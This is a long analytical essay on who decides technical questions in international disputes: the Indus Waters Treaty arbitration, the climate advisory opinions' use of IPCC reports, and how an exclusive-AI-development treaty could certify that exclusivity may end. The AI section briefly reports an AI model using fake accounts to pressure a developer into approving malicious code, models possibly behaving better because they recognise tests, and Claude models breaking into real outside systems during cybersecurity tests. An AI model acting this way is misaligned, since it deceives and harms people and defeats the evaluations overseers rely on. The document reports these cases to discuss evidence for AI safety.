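On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". According to Dawn's *Pakistan hails Hague court's supplemental award in Indus Waters case*, India said this would last until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

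The arbitrators carried on, ruling in June 2025 that India's announcement affected neither their power to decide the case nor Lino's. Their August award on how to interpret the treaty leaves less room for Lafitte's approach. It held that exceptions for hydroelectric plants must follow the treaty's own terms, not what India considers "best practices", as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* reported.

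The August award also held that a court of arbitration's interpretation of the treaty, including its reasoning, binds later courts and neutral experts. A neutral expert's decision binds a later court only on the point it decided, for the plant in question, and is not even a guideline for other dams. India had wanted the neutral expert's Baglihar ruling to count as an "authoritative interpretation".

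In May 2026 the arbitrators issued an award on maximum pondage, which Transnational Dispute Management's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* (2026) describes as a supplement to the August award. India called it "null and void", according to Scroll's *Indus Waters Treaty*.

On 31 August the arbitrators ruled unanimously that the treaty remained in force. No provision allowed one country to suspend or end it alone (Ziegler, 2026, *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*).

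On the same day the arbitrators forbade India to pour concrete for the Ratle dam above a certain level and required it to report changes to the construction schedule. The order applies until Lino gives his final decision, due in July 2027 according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*. It makes good use of both bodies, because Lino cannot stop construction himself, and without a limit India could finish the disputed parts of the dam before he rules on them.

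India rejected the ruling within hours. According to ThePrint, its foreign ministry said that the "illegally constituted" court had no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions and that the treaty remained in abeyance. India also said the ruling would not affect its projects (The New Indian Express, *India rejects Hague court's Indus Waters ruling, says it has 'no jurisdiction'*, 2026).

The suspension has had less effect on the water itself. In September, Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reported that India could still use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs. But Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that India has stopped sharing data on floods and river flow and is building canals and dams. At the UN Security Council on 18 November, a Pakistani diplomat accused India of trying to "weaponize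 water", and India's ambassador called the accusation propaganda. Two days later India repeated that its position had not changed, according to Bishnu J's *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position* (2026).

### Who decides what is technical

Lafitte needed 21 months to settle Baglihar. If Lino rules in July 2027, almost eleven years will have passed since India asked for a neutral expert, and the World Bank's pause accounts for more than five of them. Most of the delay came from the disagreement over who should decide, as the engineering is not much harder than it was at Baglihar.

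That disagreement is hard to avoid because many of the treaty's design rules mix law and engineering. For example, the treaty allows outlets in the dead storage only if they are necessary for sediment control or another technical purpose. An engineer can say whether a dam needs them, but the answer depends on how the treaty allows India to remove silt, which is a question of interpretation. It therefore makes sense to settle what the rule means before an engineer applies it to the dam.

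The award of August 2025 divides the work in roughly this way, but the arbitrators announced the division nine years into the dispute, and India does not recognise their authority to make it. The treaty lets a neutral expert decide whether a difference is on the technical list and a court of arbitration decide whether it has jurisdiction, so neither government has to accept the other's choice of body.

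The drafters could have given one person the final say on whether a case goes to an engineer or a court, with a few weeks to decide. That would not have stopped India from suspending the treaty in 2025, but an engineer could probably have ruled on both dams years earlier.

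## The climate opinions: relying on a standing scientific body

In two recent proceedings on climate change, governments already accepted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific body with 195 member countries. This spared them the kind of argument that delayed India and Pakistan for years, over who should decide technical questions about their dams. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) relied on the IPCC's reports in May 2024, and the ICJ did so throughout its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025.

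The UN General Assembly requested the ICJ's opinion in March 2023, after a campaign by Vanuatu and a group of Pacific students. The Assembly asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm. The Court heard states and international organisations for ten days in December 2024 and answered unanimously. The full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

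### How the IPCC reaches its statements

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Every five to seven years, its authors review thousands of scientific papers and report how strongly scientists agree on each point. One working group covers the physical science, another covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and a third covers ways to reduce emissions. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts.

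The member governments then endorse the reports in one of three ways, as ITLOS (2024) described. They approve each summary for policymakers line by line, adopt the longer synthesis report section by section, and accept the underlying chapters as a whole. Acceptance means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed on every sentence.

Line-by-line approval is very useful to a court because a government that has agreed to a sentence will struggle to deny it before judges, much as it would struggle to take back an admission against its own interest. But governments can insist on softer wording before they approve a sentence.

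The IPCC also grades its findings. It states some as facts and gives others a probability or a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The ICJ cited findings of several grades.

| IPCC wording | Meaning | Finding the Court cited |
|---|---|---|
| Unequivocal | Stated as a fact | Human activities have caused global warming |
| Very likely | 90–100% probability | Human influence has been the main driver of sea level rise since 1971 |
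| Likely | 66–100% probability | Human influence has raised the chance of extreme events such as heatwaves and droughts |
| More likely than not | Over 50% probability | Warming will reach 1.5°C before 2040 even if emissions are very low |
| High confidence | A judgement about the evidence, with no fixed percentage | Warming of 1.5°C is not considered "safe" for most nations |

These grades could help a court apply a standard of proof. A finding that the IPCC calls "likely" is enough on the balance of probabilities, but it might fall short of the 95 per cent standard in the trout lake example. The ICJ did not make this comparison. The percentages would also have limited use in a claim by one state against another, because they usually describe the world or a region rather than the damage in one country.

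### The private meeting with the scientists

On 26 November 2024, six days before the hearings began, the judges met nine IPCC scientists in The Hague, including the panel's chair, Jim Skea. According to the ICJ's press release *The Court meets with scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2024), the meeting was meant to improve the Court's understanding of the IPCC's key findings. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* called the meeting unusual. The Court has not published the questions or the answers.

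Michael Becker and Cecily Rose criticised the meeting in Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Not-Quite “Phantom Experts”?* (2024). In their view, it differed from the Court's old use of undisclosed experts only because the Court announced it and named the scientists. The participating states and organisations could not question the scientists or respond to what they said. Becker and Rose accepted that letting dozens of delegations ask questions might have been unworkable, but they argued that the judges could have asked their own questions in public, given the participants a transcript before the hearings, or put written questions and answers in the case file. They noted that the European Court of Human Rights also sometimes hears experts in private, but usually with the parties' representatives present and a verbatim record.

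Nicholas Robinson, an environmental law professor, defended the Court in a comment on their article. He argued that IPCC reports are public, that governments discuss them before publication, and that all the participants had access to them. He added that none of the participants had objected to the meeting.

Robinson is right that the reports needed no further testing. But a scientist who explains a report to a judge chooses what to emphasise, and no government has approved that explanation. One of the nine, Friederike Otto, is known for studying how much climate change contributes to particular extreme weather events. The Court later discussed that kind of evidence in its opinion, and the participants cannot know whether the meeting influenced that discussion. A transcript would have solved this problem and taken almost no effort to produce.

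### What the Court based on the reports

The Court said in paragraph 74 that it would rely primarily on the IPCC's reports, which the participants agreed were the best available science. It used them most directly to find that greenhouse gases are causing significant harm to the climate system. In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, Argentina had failed to prove that a single mill was harming a river.

The finding of harm matters because states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. They must act with due diligence by taking the measures a responsible government would take in their position. The Court held that this standard rises with the probability and seriousness of harm, and that new scientific knowledge can also raise it. A new IPCC report could therefore increase what governments are legally required to do without any change to a treaty. In *Gabčíkovo*,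 the Court had refused to let new environmental knowledge end an obligation, but here it accepted that it can make one stricter.

The science played a smaller part in the Court's ruling on the 1.5°C goal. The 2015 Paris Agreement set the aim of keeping warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court held in paragraph 224 that 1.5°C had become the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". It relied mainly on decisions from 2021 and 2023 in which the parties resolved to pursue the lower figure. Under the law of treaties, such decisions can count as agreements on what the treaty means. The Court added that its reading was consistent with the Paris Agreement's requirement to use the best available science.

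This was the right way to reach the number. The IPCC can say how much worse the damage would be at 2°C than at 1.5°C, but not how much damage governments should accept. The judges did not have to make that choice because the governments had already made it.

Causation was harder. Some participants argued that nobody could ever link one state's conduct to a particular loss from climate change, while others wanted the Court to presume the link. The Court rejected both positions. A state that seeks compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful act and its loss, the same test as in *Congo v. Uganda*. The Court divided this into two steps:

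- whether human-caused climate change led to the event or trend that did the damage, which science can often answer;
- how much of the damage is due to a particular state or group of states, which a court must decide on the facts of each case.

The Court also said that scientists can work out each state's total contribution to global emissions. Suppose a flood does $100 million of damage to an island, and scientists attribute half of it to climate change. If one state has produced 4 per cent of all emissions, multiplying these figures puts its share of the damage at $2 million. But the Court did not endorse this formula, and it held that emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. The state would owe compensation only for harm caused by a breach, such as failing to regulate its power stations. So a court would have to decide how much of the 4 per cent came from breaches, which depends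 on what the law required of that state at the time.

The judges disagreed about what followed from the data, as Katalin Sulyok describes in Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (2025). Judge Yusuf thought the Court had spread the blame too widely by tracing climate change to the activities of all states. He emphasised cumulative emissions since 1850, for which rich countries are mostly responsible. Judge Nolte pointed to the roughly 42 per cent of cumulative emissions that date from 1990 or later, when emerging economies were producing a growing share. Both relied on IPCC figures, but they disagreed about which emissions should count in law, and more data would not have settled that question.

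### How the law of the sea tribunal used the same source

A commission of small island states requested the Tribunal's opinion. The law of the sea requires states to take all measures "necessary" to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. The Tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions count as such pollution, so it had to say how states should determine which measures are necessary.

Some participants argued that the best available science required states to take whatever measures would keep warming within 1.5°C. Others objected that this would turn scientific information into a legal duty. The Tribunal held that science has a "crucial role" but does not by itself determine the necessary measures. States must also consider international rules, including the Paris Agreement, and may consider their own means and capabilities. They may not wait for scientific certainty before acting.

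Heidar, one of the Tribunal's judges, points out that the Tribunal explained the IPCC's confidence levels and how governments endorse its reports. The ICJ explained both more briefly. The longer explanation is worth including because it lets readers judge whether the reports deserve the weight the judges gave them.

ITLOS was less careful about its experts. The island states' commission had wanted to examine two scientists, Sarah Cooley and Shobha Maharaj, as expert witnesses on reports they had written. The Tribunal's President instead invited the commission to include them in its delegation, which put them close to the role of expert counsel. They did at least speak at a public hearing, whereas the ICJ heard its scientists in private. Neither arrangement did much harm, because ITLOS recorded that no participant had challenged the authority of the IPCC's reports.

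### Settled and contested science

Sulyok sees the ICJ's opinion as a break with the Court's earlier treatment of science. She counts 76 uses of "science" or "scientific" in 133 pages, and notes that the Court took even its basic definitions from the IPCC before turning to the treaties. In *Pulp Mills*, she argues, the majority had treated scientific evidence as a nuisance to avoid. She thinks the meeting with the scientists probably led to the change.

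The opinion shows that the Court has become more willing to use science, but it is much weaker evidence that the Court has become better at resolving scientific disputes, because there were none to resolve. In 2010 the judges avoided choosing between rival models of a river filed by Argentina and Uruguay. In 2025 the Court could adopt the IPCC's conclusions without rejecting anyone's evidence. It also did not have to apply those conclusions to a particular state, because the General Assembly had asked only about obligations and consequences in general. It left for later cases the facts most likely to divide experts, such as how much one state contributed to another's losses.

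Relying on a scientific body in this way works if the body existed before the dispute and the states in court broadly accept its findings. The IPCC had been publishing reports for more than 30 years when the General Assembly asked its question, so nobody could say it had written them to help one side. It had already assessed most of the scientific points the Court needed.

Even a long-established scientific body may not give a court conclusions it can adopt. In the hormones dispute, Europe rejected the method of JECFA, a long-standing UN committee, so the panel could not simply adopt the committee's conclusions. The whaling commission's Scientific Committee was also well established, but its members disagreed about Japan's programme. Any newer body, including the scientific panels on AI, would need time to gain the acceptance that the IPCC has.

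The IPCC is also slow. When the Court gave its opinion in July 2025, the latest IPCC report was more than two years old, and the warming figure that the Court quoted was an average for 2011 to 2020. The delay hardly mattered because newer research had not overturned the main findings, but it would matter if the answer to the legal question could change within a year.

### How states used the opinion in 2026

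On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by Vanuatu and others, supporting the opinion. It passed by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. According to Le Moli's *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (2026), the resolution described the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply with it.

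The Assembly had requested the opinion in 2023 without a vote, so governments agreed more readily to request it than to accept it. The eight opponents may have objected to the legal consequences rather than the science. Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States had all taken part in the hearings, and the Court recorded no challenge to the IPCC's reports. The American vote is harder to interpret because the US government had changed since the hearings.

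Le Moli argues that the opinion makes the IPCC's scientific authority "legally actionable". That is true in the sense that a claimant can now cite the ICJ when asking another court to trust the IPCC's reports. But the resolution did not make the opinion binding.

The resolution also asked the UN Secretary-General to report on compliance for the Assembly's session in September 2027, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*. Vishal Prasad, who leads the students' group that began the campaign for the opinion, told the association he expected more lawsuits. The EESC, an EU advisory body, used the recent rulings as the starting point for its own proposals in *Reforming climate governance in light of recent international judicial decisions* (2026).

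Campaigners were already turning to judges as political support weakened. *Climate hopes shift from politics to the courts* (Taipei Times, 2026) reported that lawsuits over the past decade had led to more climate-friendly policies in several countries, including the Netherlands and Pakistan. If one state sues another for damages, each will probably hire its own specialists to estimate how much of the loss the defendant caused. The judges would then have to choose between conflicting studies, without a text to rely on that both governments had approved in advance.

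## Proposals for exclusive AI development and the evidence on whether it could safely end

In the climate proceedings, the judges could rely on a scientific body whose reports governments had accepted for decades. A court deciding whether exclusivity could end would have much less to rely on. Exclusivity is a treaty rule that only one international project may develop the most advanced AI. Such a treaty would need ending conditions (the facts that must hold before exclusivity stops) and certification (an authoritative finding that those facts hold). Existing proposals of this kind cover at length how the restrictions would start, but contain little about how they would end.

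### A single permitted project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made the clearest case for exclusivity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Its member states would make cloud-computing companies block training runs above that limit elsewhere, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that didn't join.

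Hausenloy and colleagues reject a looser system in which companies build models and auditors check them afterwards. They argue that a model might become dangerous during training, so someone has to watch the work constantly and be able to stop it. They also expect safer designs to be slower to develop and less profitable at first, so competing companies would neglect them. They concede that many research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a monopoly.

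Under the proposal, MAGIC would start with models that are about as capable as existing ones but "provably safe", then slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. It could move on to powerful general-purpose systems once its earlier ones were "deemed to be sufficiently safe". Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would make that judgment or when anyone outside MAGIC could start developing advanced AI. In fact, they expect the computing limit for outsiders to fall over time, as better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computing power.

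*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives the decision to MAGIC's researchers and "world leaders", who could develop powerful AI once they had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely. But this is also a condition for MAGIC to go ahead, and MAGIC could remain the only developer long after it did.

Ending exclusivity would require more evidence than letting MAGIC proceed. MAGIC might show that its systems are safe when its staff run them in a guarded facility. Before other developers were allowed to build such systems, someone would also have to show that they would use the same methods, and that thieves and terrorists could not get hold of the results. A treaty that ended exclusivity "once advanced AI is safe" would not make clear how much of this a court had to find.

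### Two draft treaties

Two other proposals come with full treaty texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would prohibit every project from building superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, so it is a halt rather than a monopoly.

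Both drafts measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| | Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, with some exceptions |
| Regulated training | From 10²¹ FLOP | From 10²² FLOP |
| Who can lift the limit | A future agency with "compelling evidence" of safety | The coalition's technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
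| Disputes | Negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Notice for withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months, and the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

Miotti's treaty has an ending condition, but it may not work as intended. Article VI lets the agency lift the computing limit if it acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. But Article II bans those systems regardless of how much computing power they need, and Article VI gives the agency no power to lift that ban. The agency would also do the research itself, so it would be judging its own work, much as two experts in the hormones dispute had to judge criticism of assessments they had helped to make. Governments would also have to negotiate the agency's creation before it could do any of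 this.

If two governments disagreed about the evidence, Article XII would require them to consult and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists arbitration and judicial settlement among those means. They could therefore go to the ICJ, but only if both agreed.

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues provides a faster procedure. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is not good enough, the first state can take the matter to the Executive Council. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's ruling. The Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. CARU, the commission for the River Uruguay, had the same weakness.

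Article XI has no court clause. Scher and colleagues modelled it partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They note in their commentary that the convention encourages members to refer cases to the ICJ where appropriate, but they left that step out of their draft.

They discuss the end of the halt in the paper that introduces the draft. The conditions might include:

- a field of research with a "years-long track record" of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend;
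- an established consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

The halt might therefore end with a project rather like MAGIC, and a later treaty would have to say when that project's monopoly ended.

None of these conditions appears in the draft's articles on amendment, duration and withdrawal. The agreement lasts indefinitely, and the Council can amend it by consensus. Other members may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on the result. The technical body can also raise the training limit if neither Council member, the United States or China, objects. The two countries could therefore end the halt gradually without anyone finding that superintelligence was safe, and either could keep the halt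 in place regardless of the evidence.

Under both drafts, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government tired of waiting for certification could use this clause to leave Miotti's treaty and start building. It would gain little by leaving the other agreement, because it would lose its chips, and if it tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

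### Three kinds of ending condition

Drafters who wanted to say exactly when exclusivity ends could use:

- **a measured quantity**, such as a limit on computing power or a score for how well a model predicts text;
- **a prescribed evaluation**, in which a named body runs a named safety test and the models pass;
- **an open judgment**, such as the "compelling evidence" in Miotti's treaty.

The best-known open judgment is in a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in".

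A court could most easily apply a test based on a measured quantity, but developers can currently measure only what a model can do, not whether it is safe. If the test were instead an open judgment about safety, the court would have to decide what counts as proof.

### A measured quantity: the argument over perplexity

Computing power is a poor long-term guide to how dangerous a model is. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in five years would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 243 times that limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms.

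In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development together. But KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that there was no agreed way to measure the pace of development. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well a model does this on text it has not seen, and lower is better. Companies usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If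 OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were guessing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Since such a small drop separates the first ChatGPT from models that can solve open mathematical problems, a treaty limit on perplexity would have to be very precise.

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would stop at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A condition for ending exclusive AI development has to establish when companies can go on, as the milestone does, and a loss figure cannot establish that.

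Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, so the two companies agree that labs need some common measure. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for good outputs, which can greatly improve it without changing the loss they recorded earlier. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

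This seems to rule out using loss alone. The figures are also hard to compare, because each company measures its models on its own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model could get a different loss at each company. An independent body could solve that problem by testing every model on the same secret text. The Rupture Brief noted that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

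### A prescribed evaluation: what a pass would prove

If a treaty named a safety test, a court would mainly have to check that the right body had run it properly and reported a pass. The drafters would have to choose a test that predicts how a model behaves outside testing, and researchers do not yet know how to build a reliable one.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If they did recognise it, their better scores would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In its report on using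 AI agents to reduce alignment failures, Anthropic warned that such evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

Records of a model's behaviour outside planned tests could help, but someone has to find the relevant ones. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found it in August, in transcripts it had overlooked, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Outside review therefore helped to correct an incomplete answer from an honest company that had every reason to look.

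Drafters would also have to decide who may change the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to update its thresholds, but under a treaty, whoever could change the test could end or prolong exclusivity. If nobody could change it, developers might eventually train models to pass it without making them safer.

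### An open judgment: how far experts agree

A court that had to find a "broad scientific consensus" would first have to decide who counts as a scientist in this field and how many of them must agree. Surveys could help. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A treaty could end exclusivity when that share fell below, say, 5 per cent. The court could then check a number instead of making an open judgment, but the survey would measure only what researchers believe, and they could all be wrong. Whether there is "strong public buy-in" is not a scientific question.

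Anthropic's risk reports on its own models are the closest thing to the evidence a court would receive. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low.

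The August report claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". It bases this on four narrower claims, two of which are worded only as "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together make a strong one if they are independent. For example, two independent checks that each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time would both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But if the model can fool both checks in the same way, for instance by recognising when it is being tested, they could still both miss it 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

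In October, three METR researchers assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

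Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic would do little to help a state that wanted exclusivity to end. Once it ended, other developers would be free to build more capable systems, and nobody could rely on limited capabilities to keep those safe.

METR also criticized Anthropic's case on AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from such AI was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it disagreed about whether those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought they plausibly had.

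Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. The researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgments that they had discussed and felt strongly confident about. It reached an estimated 77 per cent on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because their scores were far apart.

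Even the 77 per cent figure is for the easier comparisons. However, the study asked which research was more promising, and experts might agree more about whether a finished system is safe. The rise in agreement also suggests some of the early disagreement was shallow, and Baig and colleagues found that a few researchers had misread a proposal.

A court could not yet rely on an AI model to settle the matter. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, among the leading models on general tests, scored close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

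### Evidence that only the developer holds

For METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A court that read only the public version would have had too favourable a picture. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions.

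Outside evaluators have since gained more access. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

Anthropic could still remove confidential details from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations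 were unsure how to put it together. Anyone checking METR's conclusions would have to trust its account of the redacted evidence.

Exclusivity would make this problem worse. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, MAGIC's scientists would work on computers cut off from the internet and could go to prison for revealing secrets. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from its own member states. These precautions make sense if the research is dangerous, but a government that believed the ending conditions had been met might have no way to prove it. MAGIC would also have no rival companies to point out weaknesses in its claims, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's yardstick.

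### The scientific panels on AI

Two international projects could in time play a role like the IPCC's. The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of research on advanced AI by more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments nominate advisers to it but do not approve its text line by line. The UN General Assembly created the other project, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and summarise existing research each year without recommending policies. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026, which is a serious weakness for any treaty that depends on American consent.

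According to *Anthropic's Autonomous Alignment Researcher Outperforms Humans*, experts found in the 2026 safety report that pre-release tests increasingly fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. This is consistent with METR's doubts and Anthropic's warnings about its own evaluations. The broadest agreement at present is therefore that the evidence is weak, which would help a state opposing certification more than one seeking it.

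Neither group has the job of deciding whether a particular AI system is safe. Both work mainly from existing research, so they would miss the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers. A treaty could give one of them access to the exclusive project and ask it to report on the ending conditions, but governments would first have to trust it with some of the world's most closely guarded information.

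## A worked case: a state asks the Court to declare the AI conditions met

No treaty on exclusive AI development exists, so the following dispute is invented. Suppose that 60 states, including the United States and China, give one international consortium the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Exclusivity lasts until three conditions hold together:

- the chip condition: monitored AI chips have made up at least 95 per cent of the known stock for twelve months;
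- the test condition: an accredited panel has passed a system under a published protocol;
- the safety condition: advanced AI "can be developed safely".

Eastland, a mid-sized member whose companies want to build advanced AI, announces that all three conditions are met. By its count, inspectors have monitored 9.6 million of the 10 million known chips (96 per cent) for over a year. The panel passed one of the consortium's systems in March, and Eastland's scientists have written a long report arguing that other developers could now work safely. The United States, China and several other members deny that any of the conditions is met. The treaty does not say who should certify them, so Eastland asks the International Court of Justice for a declaration.

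### Whether the Court could hear the case

Eastland needs the consent of every state it sues, and it could not get that consent from general declarations. According to the United Nations record of these declarations, the United States gave notice on 7 October 1985 that it was ending its declaration. In 1972 the People's Republic of China told the UN that it did not recognise the declaration an earlier Chinese government had made in 1946.

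States that accept the Court's general jurisdiction often exclude the subjects they care about most. Britain excludes disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also accepted jurisdiction and are parties to the case. A government could write a similar exclusion for AI.

The treaty would therefore need a jurisdiction clause. States often rely on such clauses. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) counts 111 cases that one state brought on the basis of the other's earlier consent, 59 of which relied on at least one clause in a treaty on a particular subject. But some treaties let a state join without accepting the clause. China rejected the article that sends disputes to the Court when it joined the Genocide Convention, and the United States joined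 on condition that no case against it could go ahead without its specific consent.

An AI treaty would have to forbid such reservations, and Washington and Beijing might then refuse to sign. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives those two governments the most power, has no court clause.

If a member were leaving the treaty, a long notice period would give Eastland time to sue. Colombia gave the required year's notice in 2012 that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty on settling disputes, after losing a case to Nicaragua. Nicaragua brought another case within that year, and the Court held that it had jurisdiction. But the United States could leave the treaty, as Japan left the whaling convention, and if it had done so by the time the Court ruled, Eastland would gain little from a judgment about exclusivity.

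Eastland could not sue the consortium, because only states can be parties. If governments had set it up as an international organisation, the Court could at least ask it for information. The judgment would bind only the states in the case and any that intervened. If Eastland sued just the United States and China, the other 57 members could keep treating exclusivity as in force. The treaty should therefore provide that a ruling on the ending conditions binds every member, and that members must make the consortium obey it.

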